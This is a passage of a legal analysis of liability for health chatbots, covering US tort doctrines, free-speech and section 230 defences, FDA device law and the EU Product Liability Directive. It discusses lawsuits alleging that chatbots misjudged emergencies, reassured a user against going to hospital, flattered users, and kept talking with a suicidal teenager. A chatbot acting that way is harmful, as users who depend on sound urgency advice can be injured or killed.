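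Pressman relies on a 2015 survey that counted 24 states with some version of the rule. Seventeen states had rejected it by then. The 24 are Ohio, Indiana, Illinois, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Iowa, Missouri, Kansas and North Dakota in the Midwest; Washington, Montana, Wyoming, Utah, Nevada, Arizona and New Mexico in the West; New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts in the Northeast; and Delaware, West Virginia, Louisiana and Oklahoma in the South. Oregon's supreme court accepted the rule in 2017, and Maryland's highest court confirmed its rejection of the rule in 2022.

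California is not on the list of states that accept the lost-chance theory. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a jury awarded $321,400 to a man whose doctors had diagnosed his lung cancer late. An appeal court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury about lost chances. The court, as quoted by Bexis, called a more lenient standard "contrary to sound logic, legal precedent, and public policy". Bexis adds that California has rejected the theory in product cases too. However, in *Crosby v. United States* (1999), a federal court in Alaska listed California among the states with conflicting decisions. Even so, a claimant who sues OpenAI in California should expect to win all of her damages or none.

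Moving the case to Massachusetts might not help, because courts confine the rule almost entirely to medical malpractice. One reason they give is that medicine has unusually good survival statistics, but this doesn't justify excluding the headache case, since the figures for a burst artery are the same whether a doctor or a chatbot caused the delay. The other reason is that doctors undertake to give their patients the best odds they can. A developer makes no such promise to someone who types a question into a free chatbot, although one that advertises help with recognising emergencies comes closer. The hospital chatbot fits the rule best, because the hospital already owes its patients that duty.

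Critics of the rule say that it makes defendants pay for harm they may not have caused. But under the all-or-nothing rule, a developer that gave the same bad advice to thousands of people would, on the figures above, pay none of them, although its advice had injured 25 out of every 55.

### People and chatbots in the Oxford trial

The woman got a bad answer despite giving a good description, but often the description is part of the problem. Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and his colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the 1,298 participants, all from the United Kingdom, worked with ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name a possible cause and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups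 each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever it liked, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than about 44 per cent, no better than the control group (Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*).

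The gap between the models' results on their own and users' results with their help is very large for naming the condition but much smaller for judging urgency, which matters more in an under-triage case. Even with the full facts, the models chose the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time, so users are not solely to blame for the poor results.

All three models date from 2024. GPT-4o is the model in the Winters and Nelson suits, so the trial is relevant to them, but newer models may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also only imagining that they had the symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them differently.

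The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three explanations for the results. People often did not know what information to provide, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good advice with bad. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed like the woman's in similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

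A user who leaves out a symptom because she does not know it matters has hardly been careless, although OpenAI could cite this trial to argue that users cause many of the errors themselves. A telephone nurse would ask how quickly the headache came on. If a developer knows that its users leave such things out, releasing a chatbot that does not ask is a design choice, and under product law, makers are expected to design for the users they can foresee. The same goes for a chatbot whose advice changes when the wording changes trivially. It is fairer to blame the user if the chatbot asks the right question and she answers falsely, or if it tells her plainly to go to hospital and she stays at home.

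Ordinary people can also get good answers. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in late 2024 in which 34 people at an American university put 212 health queries to four models. Physicians judged about 76 per cent of the answers valid. The participants were enthusiasts, though, and the organisers offered $1,000 for the entries with the most harmful answers. A lawyer who wanted to use one of those answers in court would first have to show that an ordinary user might have asked the same question.

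### Comparative fault, drug use and earlier illness

If the jury finds that the user was also careless, comparative fault reduces her damages. California adopted this rule for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). If her damages were $1 million and she bore 20 per cent of the blame, she would receive $800,000. In California she could recover something even if she were 90 per cent to blame. Since 2023, Florida has barred most negligence claims by people who bear more than half the blame, so Scott Winters, who lives there, has a reason to prefer California law.

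The chatbot told the woman to see a doctor if the pain persisted. If the pain was as bad in the evening as it had been in the morning, a jury might assign her a modest share of the blame for waiting longer. Her share would probably be larger with the chatbot that refused, because it told her to consult a professional and she took a painkiller instead.

Drug use raises a further difficulty for Nelson's parents because some states reject claims from people whose own crimes led to their injuries. In *Orzel v. Scott Drug* (1995), Michigan's supreme court rejected a claim against a pharmacy by a man who had become addicted to a stimulant he had obtained illegally. But in 2015 West Virginia's highest court let people who admitted to drug offences sue the doctors and pharmacies that had supplied them, and left the jury to compare the blame. California has a narrow statutory bar for people convicted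 of a felony that led to their injury, so Nelson's parents are more likely to have their damages reduced than to lose the claim entirely on this ground.

Nelson's parents could try to limit any reduction in damages for his share of the fault by using a rule from medical cases. A drunk driver who needs surgery can sue a careless surgeon for full damages, because courts disregard the fault that created the need for treatment. The parents could argue that Nelson's kratom use was likewise the reason he needed advice. The rule would not obviously cover the alcohol, and it applies to services, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that ChatGPT is a product.

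An earlier illness does not count as the claimant's fault. A defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if a healthier person would have recovered, so the woman's high blood pressure does not reduce her damages. But the developer pays only for the harm it added. It did not cause the first bleed, just as OpenAI did not cause the mental illness David Rosenthal already had when he sought ChatGPT's help.

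### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

OpenAI combined several of these defences in November 2025, when it answered the suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. It said that a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had reported risk factors going back several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). In the alternative, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Futurism). It also relied on its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

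The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management (2025)). California law gives this reply some support. Misuse is a complete defense to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise the jury weighs it when deciding the user's share of the blame. A company that writes a rule against a particular use has foreseen that use, and asking a chatbot about a headache is not misuse in any ordinary sense.

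The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, since they suggest that one more would have made no difference. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. This defence is weaker against Winters's allegations, because he says that ChatGPT reassured him when he asked about going to hospital.

### Chat logs and withdrawn models

Unlike most injured people, chatbot users often have a timestamped written record of the advice they received. The log can show what the user knew and what she left out. It shows what she did afterwards, including whether she followed the advice, only if she wrote about it later.

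Both sides can quote selectively from chat logs. OpenAI said the Raine family's complaint contained "selective portions" of their son's chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Word counts also leave out context. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died, said that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count shows that a theme recurred, but the jury would also need to know who introduced it and how the boy responded.

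Claimants give up some of their privacy to provide this evidence. A woman who sues over one answer about a headache may have to hand over months of messages about her health, her marriage and her drinking, and the defence will search them for other causes. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that such cases involve private information that requires sensitivity. A judge can limit what the lawyers see and keep it from the public, but earlier conversations about headaches would be hard to exclude.

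A log proves only what the chatbot answered once. To find out how it would have answered if the user had mentioned another symptom, or if OpenAI had switched off the chatbot's memory, experts would have to run altered versions of the conversation many times on the original model. For GPT-4o, that means getting a copy from OpenAI.

The two sides would then argue about whether the tests were fair. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, OpenAI said ChatGPT reproduced articles only in response to "intentionally manipulated prompts", and some users found such results difficult or impossible to repeat (Columbia Journalism Review). A health claimant can avoid much of that argument by running the tests with her own messages, unedited and in their original order.

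Claimants in the coordinated California cases could share the cost of this work. In July 2026 their lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). One preserved copy of GPT-4o could serve many of these suits. If OpenAI could not produce a working copy because it had deliberately suppressed the evidence, California jurors could hold that against the company. They probably could not do so if OpenAI had retired the model in the ordinary course of business before anyone threatened to sue.

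## Free speech, platform immunity and federal device law

A claimant who proves that a breach or defect injured her can still lose if federal law protects the developer. OpenAI and its rivals could seek that protection under the First Amendment, the statute that shields online platforms, or medical device law.

### Free speech and professional advice

The First Amendment restrains governments, but since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court has also applied it to damages that courts award for speech. The protection is strong for people who address the general public. Someone who writes a diet book does not know who will read it, and might not write it if she had to compensate every reader harmed by following it. The court that ruled for the publisher of the mushroom guide had a similar worry.

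Patients have long been able to sue doctors for malpractice over bad advice, even though advice is speech. Justice Byron White offered an explanation in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about a man who kept publishing investment newsletters after regulators had revoked his registration as an adviser. In White's view, someone who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgement for that client is practising a profession, while someone who sends the same opinion to every subscriber is publishing.

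By that test, the chatbot's "probably a migraine" looks more like professional advice than like an article about migraine, because it answered one woman about her own symptoms. The developer would reply that friends and newspaper advice columnists do the same without practising medicine. That reply is weakest for the product linked to her medical records.

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* made the line between advice and speech less certain. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who used only conversation, not drugs or physical methods, had challenged a Colorado law that barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado said it was regulating treatment, and two lower courts agreed. Eight of the nine justices sided with Chiles and sent the case back for much stricter review. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that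 talk does not become conduct because a state calls it therapy, and that licensed professionals have much the same speech rights as everyone else. The law was especially suspect because it favoured one viewpoint by letting counsellors affirm a young client's identity but not help to change it.

Gorsuch rejected Colorado's comparison of its ban to malpractice suits, which also penalise bad advice. A malpractice claimant must prove that a breach of duty injured her, which leaves "breathing room" for speech, whereas Colorado could fine a counsellor or take away her licence without showing that she had hurt anyone. The post *Chiles v. Salazar* on Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, concludes that malpractice liability for talk therapy appears to survive. It adds that free speech law is generally more permissive of compensation for a specific injury than of licensing rules, criminal penalties or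 injunctions.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the reasoning threatens many licensing and malpractice rules, according to *The Counselor Will See You Now*. Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* also describes a risk to many government regulations of professionals' speech. On malpractice, the majority's wording favours a less alarming reading, but Gorsuch was discussing traditional claims against professionals, and an AI developer would say it has never been a professional.

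If courts extend his reasoning to chatbots, the woman's negligence claim should be fairly safe because it requires the same kind of proof. Strict liability is more vulnerable because it does not require carelessness. The order Scott Winters wants against answers on diagnosis and treatment is the most vulnerable, because it would limit what ChatGPT could tell millions of people who have suffered no injury.

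Such an order would restrict speech by subject rather than viewpoint. The Court normally applies strict scrutiny to these restrictions too, so the government must prove that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law on what doctors and counsellors say would raise a "different and more difficult question". A court could rely on her opinion to uphold a rule that chatbots must tell people with emergency symptoms to go to hospital, because the rule would not suppress any side of a debate.

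### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

*Chiles* concerned a person talking to her clients, but whether anyone is speaking when a chatbot answers is unsettled. Judge Conway left that question open in *Garcia*. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that free speech principles clearly protect many chatbot outputs. AEI's *Suicides Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* agrees and says that protection would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the claimant could show unlawful incitement to violence. Requiring incitement goes too far for health advice. Telling someone to lie down in a dark room does not incite violence, and patients who sue doctors over bad advice have never had to prove incitement.

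A developer that raises a free speech defense has to say whose speech it is. In the Nippon Life case, OpenAI called ChatGPT a tool and not a person, according to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026). A tool with no thoughts of its own is unlikely to count as a speaker. OpenAI could instead claim the words as its own expression, but that would make it harder to deny responsibility when the advice harms a user.

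An AI company can base a First Amendment defense on its users' right to receive information. The free speech group FIRE made a broad case for protection in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which backed Character.AI's attempt to appeal and called AI an integral tool for communication, finding information and creating knowledge. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that courts should stop asking whether the machine is a speaker, because the human audience's rights are enough to trigger scrutiny. It also concedes that, without limits, this idea could defeat the regulation of every product that emits words. A talking blood pressure monitor, for instance, should still be subject to product law even though its owner wants to hear the reading.

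The woman in the headache case had an interest in receiving a sound answer, and a rule that compensates her for a dangerous one does not obviously restrict that interest. But other users could lose useful health information if developers became too afraid of lawsuits to provide it. The right to receive information is therefore a better argument against a sweeping order than against damages for one proven injury.

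Courts may answer the speech question first in cases about violence. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, thought those suits could produce a definitive ruling. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling for OpenAI there would not settle the health cases, because courts have often hesitated to blame publishers for a reader's crime, while the woman with the headache only did what the chatbot suggested.

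### Section 230 and "another information content provider"

Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, mainly to protect online services from liability for what their users post. A Massachusetts court set out the test in a case about Instagram, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains. The defendant must show three things:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
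2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

A chatbot developer can probably meet the first condition, and the second if the complaint is about an answer. The third is the obstacle, because the statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and the developer's model composed the sentence about migraine. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote section 230, agrees that it does not protect chatbots. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the same view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Even Lanphear, who defends companies, expects the defence to have limited use for AI health tools.

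Some defendants also seem to doubt that section 230 protects AI output. Character.AI did not raise it in *Garcia*, as a commentator pointed out to Fortune (2025). Google had an obvious chance to raise it in Robby Starbuck's defamation suit, which a Delaware judge allowed to continue. But section 230 is not among the three arguments by Google that Adams (2026) lists in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Those concerned damages, whether anyone had received the statements, and whether Google had acted with the state of mind that a public figure must prove.

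The best counter-argument is that a chatbot's material comes from other people. Users write the prompts, and other authors wrote the web pages that the model learns from or quotes. If a chatbot used web search and repeated a dangerous passage word for word, its developer would have a reasonable claim to protection for that passage. But the woman in the headache case supplied only her symptoms, and the chatbot added the likely diagnosis and the advice to wait.

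Judge Richard Seeborg considered a similar argument about prompts in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the fraudsters gave Meta's advertising tool a message and that Meta's AI then wrote new text and made images to promote it. In March 2026 Seeborg held that section 230 did not protect Meta on those allegations. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the wording without the fraudsters' inspiration, but that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a suit by people who alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread such advertisements.

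In his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Eric Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read to deny protection to anything new that a model writes but keep it for text that the model copies from a user or an existing source. Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case in June, because a federal securities statute bars state-law suits of this type over false statements, and the investors had argued that Meta helped to write the statements. A health claimant would not face that statute, but the case shows that an argument that defeats one federal defence can strengthen another.

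Section 230 may still protect other uses of AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court in the same federal district held that a website does not lose that protection by using generative AI to moderate what users post, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts*. A health chatbot differs from a moderation tool because it writes the advice that the user follows, rather than deciding whether other people's posts stay online.

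*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further than *Bouck*. A ten-year-old girl died after attempting a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. Another user had made the video, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and so fell outside section 230. It relied on a Supreme Court decision that treated a platform's choices about content as expression protected by the First Amendment. Judges in California, who follow a different appeals court, still protect recommendations, as *Suddeth* shows.

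The woman does not need *Anderson*, because the chatbot did more than recommend someone else's words. The decision could still help her if OpenAI defends an answer as its own speech under the First Amendment, because OpenAI could then hardly attribute the same answer to somebody else under section 230. OpenAI could avoid that contradiction by relying on listeners' rights instead, but it would still lack the third-party author that section 230 requires.

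A claimant can also avoid section 230 by suing over a system's design or safety features rather than its answers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that courts have sometimes allowed such claims even when other people's content contributed to the harm. Winters's allegations about memory and flattery might qualify as claims of this kind.

The hospital chatbot is a harder case because the hospital offers the service but the developer's model writes the answers. The hospital could therefore say the information came from another provider. Its best evidence would be that it never edits what the model produces. The injured user's lawyer would respond that the hospital is partly responsible for the content because it wrote the chatbot's instructions and gave it the hospital's name. If a court accepted the hospital's defence, the user would have to seek damages from the developer.

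Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, call this a huge change because the statute's main benefit was getting bad cases dismissed at the start. A company that loses on section 230 will now probably find it harder to appeal before trial, and trials are expensive even for defendants who win.

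### When a chatbot is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as something intended for use in diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded some software from this definition in 2016, including certain programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and some that advise health professionals. The FDA issued new guidance on both types in January 2026.

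Clinical decision support is software that helps someone make a medical decision. The exclusion covers it only when the user is a health professional who can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The January guidance gives developers more freedom to offer a doctor a single recommendation, but it does not extend the exclusion to advice for patients. The general wellness policy covers low-risk products for purposes such as sleep and fitness. Lanphear describes it as limited to products that do not refer to diagnosis, treatment or specific diseases.

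The chatbot in the headache case fits neither excluded category, because it advised a patient and named a disease. But a product outside the exclusions is a device only if it meets the basic definition, which depends on what the company intends people to use it for. OpenAI addresses intended use directly by stating that its health feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, of Harvard, think the statement fails. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, they point out that the FDA judges a company's intention objectively, and can consider a product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its actual use, as well as its advertising. OpenAI knows that people describe symptoms to its chatbot, and Martin and Peile treat the lack of guardrails against self-diagnosis as a design choice.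 They add that a single function intended for diagnosis can bring a product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.

Their argument is weakest where it infers intention from knowledge. Medical encyclopedia publishers and search engine companies know that people will use their products to diagnose themselves, but few people would call either product a medical device. The argument is considerably stronger for the linked product, because the FDA could rely on the developer's own advertising instead of inferring the product's purpose from how customers use it. The developer's denial is more believable for the free chatbot, which also writes poems and computer code.

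Classifying a chatbot as a medical device would also produce evidence for claimants. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products to the FDA, which publishes many of the reports. DeVerna and colleagues observe that a harmful chatbot conversation leaves no record outside the company. A claimant therefore has no public file of similar injuries to help her prove that the developer knew of the danger.

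### Why approval protects a maker and staying unregulated does not

Under pre-emption, federal law displaces state law, including injury claims. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. How much this protects a maker depends on how closely the FDA has examined the device.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court held that state negligence and product liability claims would add to the federal requirements, because a jury could demand a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved. Federal law therefore barred Riegel's claims, whatever their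 merits. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty.

Lora Lohr had more success in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker as substantially equivalent to older devices, but had not approved its design. According to the Court, this kind of review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. Because the FDA had not required any particular design, Lohr's state claim about the design did not conflict with a federal requirement, and she could sue.

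The developer of a chatbot that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved has a weaker preemption defense than Medtronic had for Lohr's pacemaker. The FDA has set no requirements for the chatbot's design, so a state jury's verdict would not conflict with any federal requirement under the 1976 law. A developer that insists its chatbot is not a device avoids federal review but also gives up the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*.

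That protection would be difficult to get. Nearly all the medical AI that the FDA has authorised went through one of its less demanding review processes, which usually do not bar injury claims. Premarket approval also applies to a particular design, and a maker generally needs permission for changes that affect safety. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to get the FDA to agree in advance to the changes it could make, or risk selling a version that the agency had not approved.

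The woman cannot sue simply because the FDA never reviewed the chatbot. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients injured by bone screws alleged that a consultant had deceived the FDA to get the screws cleared. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because policing fraud on the FDA is the federal government's job. Lanphear reads *Buckman* as also blocking a claim that a company should have submitted its product for review. She still expects claimants to tell juries that a developer avoided scrutiny, and thinks this could influence jurors. The developer would ask the judge to exclude that argument. The woman would be safer bringing a state-law claim that the chatbot was badly designed, which she can do without mentioning the FDA.

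### Federal moves against state AI laws

State legislatures have been more active than Congress. Martin and Peile count more than 200 AI statutes across 48 states, mostly about transparency, consumer protection and children. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that authorised the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

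An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The most likely targets are laws written for AI, such as California's ban on chatbots that imply they hold a medical licence. If a court struck down that ban, claimants like Bowen Wan's parents would lose one possible basis for negligence per se, but the general law of negligence and product defects would remain.

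An act of Congress could do much more, and its effect on injury claims might depend on whether it uses the word "requirement". In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court read that word to include duties that judges and juries enforce, as well as those in statutes and regulations. If Congress barred states from imposing their own requirements on AI systems without expressly preserving injury claims, developers would argue that it had abolished most of the claims now pending against OpenAI.

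## Liability in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to software. It replaces a product liability directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). The directive treats software as a product whether people pay for it or use it free, and whether they download it or use it online, so it covers the program behind a consumer health chatbot. But it does not count information as a product, so it is uncertain whether a user can claim for a wrong answer.

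### From directive to national law

A directive binds the member states, which must write its rules into their own law, a step called transposition. An injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company. If her country misses the transposition deadline, she can only ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for the delay.

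EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and many were running late that summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

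The date of release also matters, because older products stay under the 1985 directive. A chatbot that has been on the European market for years counts as a new product from the day its developer makes a "substantial modification" to it, even if the developer presents the change as only an update. Unless safety rules set another threshold, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the company's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A new model that reads medical records could well qualify, but a small change of tone probably would not.

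### The horseradish poultice

On 31 December 2016, a columnist with expertise in herbal medicine recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain in a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung*. He told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when he should have written minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, lost twice and appealed to Austria's supreme court, which asked the EU's top court whether the newspaper was a defective product.

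A newspaper that printed harmful health advice was not a defective product under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). The court reasoned that a defect has to lie in the product's own characteristics, and that the advice, which was about horseradish, had nothing to do with the newspaper as an object. The newspaper was only the medium for a service, and the directive did not cover services. The reader could still bring a fault-based claim under national law.

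### Information, or the behaviour of software

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, thinks the result would be the same for a chatbot. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), a written opinion for the German parliament, he concedes that the new directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), has weakened the court's reasoning because it covers some digital services. But he relies on recital 13, an explanatory paragraph in the directive's preamble, which excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books. On his reading, even grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot creates no product liability.

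A developer could also argue that, because the newspaper's reader had no strict liability claim over the horseradish column, it would be unfair to give one to the user of a chatbot that repeated the column word for word. The legislators wanted claimants to have the same protection whatever the technology.

The claimant can respond that a chatbot, unlike an e-book, generates its words by running. The European Parliament and Council recognised in recital 13 that software can cause damage "through its execution", and added in recital 32 that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A health chatbot that tells people with emergencies to stay at home performs its main function badly, whereas the *Kronen-Zeitung* was a sound newspaper that contained a misprint.

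The legislators' own examples help her too. The legislators treat a navigation system's live traffic data as part of the product, although that data gives the driver only information. They expect courts to consider whether a smoke alarm has failed in its purpose, and an alarm that stays silent does harm only by failing to inform. Recitals also cannot override the articles they introduce, and the article that makes software a product has no exception for information.

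Wagner defends the exclusion by arguing that the idea of a defect is too crude for weighing freedom of information against the protection of personality, which includes reputation. That is a good reason to keep defamation out of product law, but nobody's reputation is at stake in the headache case. As in America, the claimant has the better argument where the complaint is that the software misjudged urgency. Wagner's reading would be more convincing if the chatbot had accurately quoted a bad web page. Until the Court of Justice rules, a careful lawyer would also plead fault.

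Other experts who advised the German parliament favoured broad coverage without settling this point. Rupert Bellinghausen, who has represented companies in product cases for 30 years, saw no reason for AI applications to carry less liability than hardware, according to the Bundestag's hearing transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026). Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna wanted the German law to state that "software" includes digital services. She notes in her opinion, in the Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut*, that this could decide whether people can claim for addiction or depression caused by the design of games and social media. Winters's complaints about flattery and memory also concern design, so in Europe the exclusion of information would be less likely to bar them than to bar a complaint about one answer.

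### The headache case under the new rules

Suppose the woman with the headache lives in a member state that has transposed the directive, used a chatbot released there in 2027, and persuades the court that the chatbot's answer was the behaviour of software. If the developer has no base in the EU, she can sue the chatbot's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU, as well as the developer.

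A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The court considers the product's design, presentation and foreseeable uses, including misuse that is not unreasonable. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers could argue that an algorithm that misses a lesion performs poorly but is not unsafe. That argument is hard to make about software that gives dangerous instructions, such as telling someone with a bleeding artery to lie down and wait.

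The on-screen reminder to check important facts would not protect the developer from liability, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The woman could cite a rival chatbot that misses fewer emergencies as evidence of what the public can expect, but the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

**Disclosure.** Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for its test results on sudden headaches. The company may also have to compile new documents. This is a larger change in Europe than it would be in America, since many European courts give claimants little access to a company's files.

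Businesses fear that lawsuits could expose their secrets. Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the Bundestag hearing that a competitor could secretly finance a lawsuit to obtain them. Courts can restrict who sees the evidence, and the German bill added a fine of up to €100,000 or a year's detention for misusing it.

**Presumptions of defect.** She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

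1. The developer fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. The damage came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a product defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, but a fluent wrong answer fits that test poorly. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them after disclosure because of technical or scientific complexity, provided she shows that whatever is presumed is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this presumption easier to obtain, and the law firm Reed Smith suspects that the wording could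 conflict with the directive.

**Causation.** If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. This could reverse the result the patient would get in California, where her claim fails because the chance that the delay caused her bad outcome is only 45 per cent. In Europe she would argue that late treatment of a bleed is a typical result of a chatbot that under-triages. The developer would then have to rebut the presumption, and its statistics show only a 55 per cent chance that she would have fared badly anyway. That may not be enough where national courts demand a high degree of probability, and she would then recover in full. She could still lose where a defendant need only raise serious doubt. Wei and colleagues note that France and Italy also compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

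The presumptions respond to a weakness in the old system. A study cited by Wei and colleagues found only 547 litigated product liability cases across 25 member states between 2000 and 2016. Bellinghausen worries that courts will now overcorrect. For example, the maker of an artificial hip that failed might find the presumption very hard to rebut even if the patient had been running marathons.

Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A European user with a claim like David Rosenthal's could qualify if doctors certified the damage, but ordinary distress would not qualify. National law determines whether claimants can recover for pain and suffering in addition to financial losses.

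A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. A chatbot developer cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update it supplied, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The chatbot stays within the developer's control because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change it at any time. If an update in March made the answers less cautious and the woman asked her question in April, the company could not defend itself by pointing to the original release date.

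Under the state-of-the-art defence, a developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. Its own ignorance of the defect is not enough. Testing can reveal that a system tends to underestimate the urgency of headaches, so the defence looks weak here. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a German manufacturer used it successfully, and Finland does not allow it.

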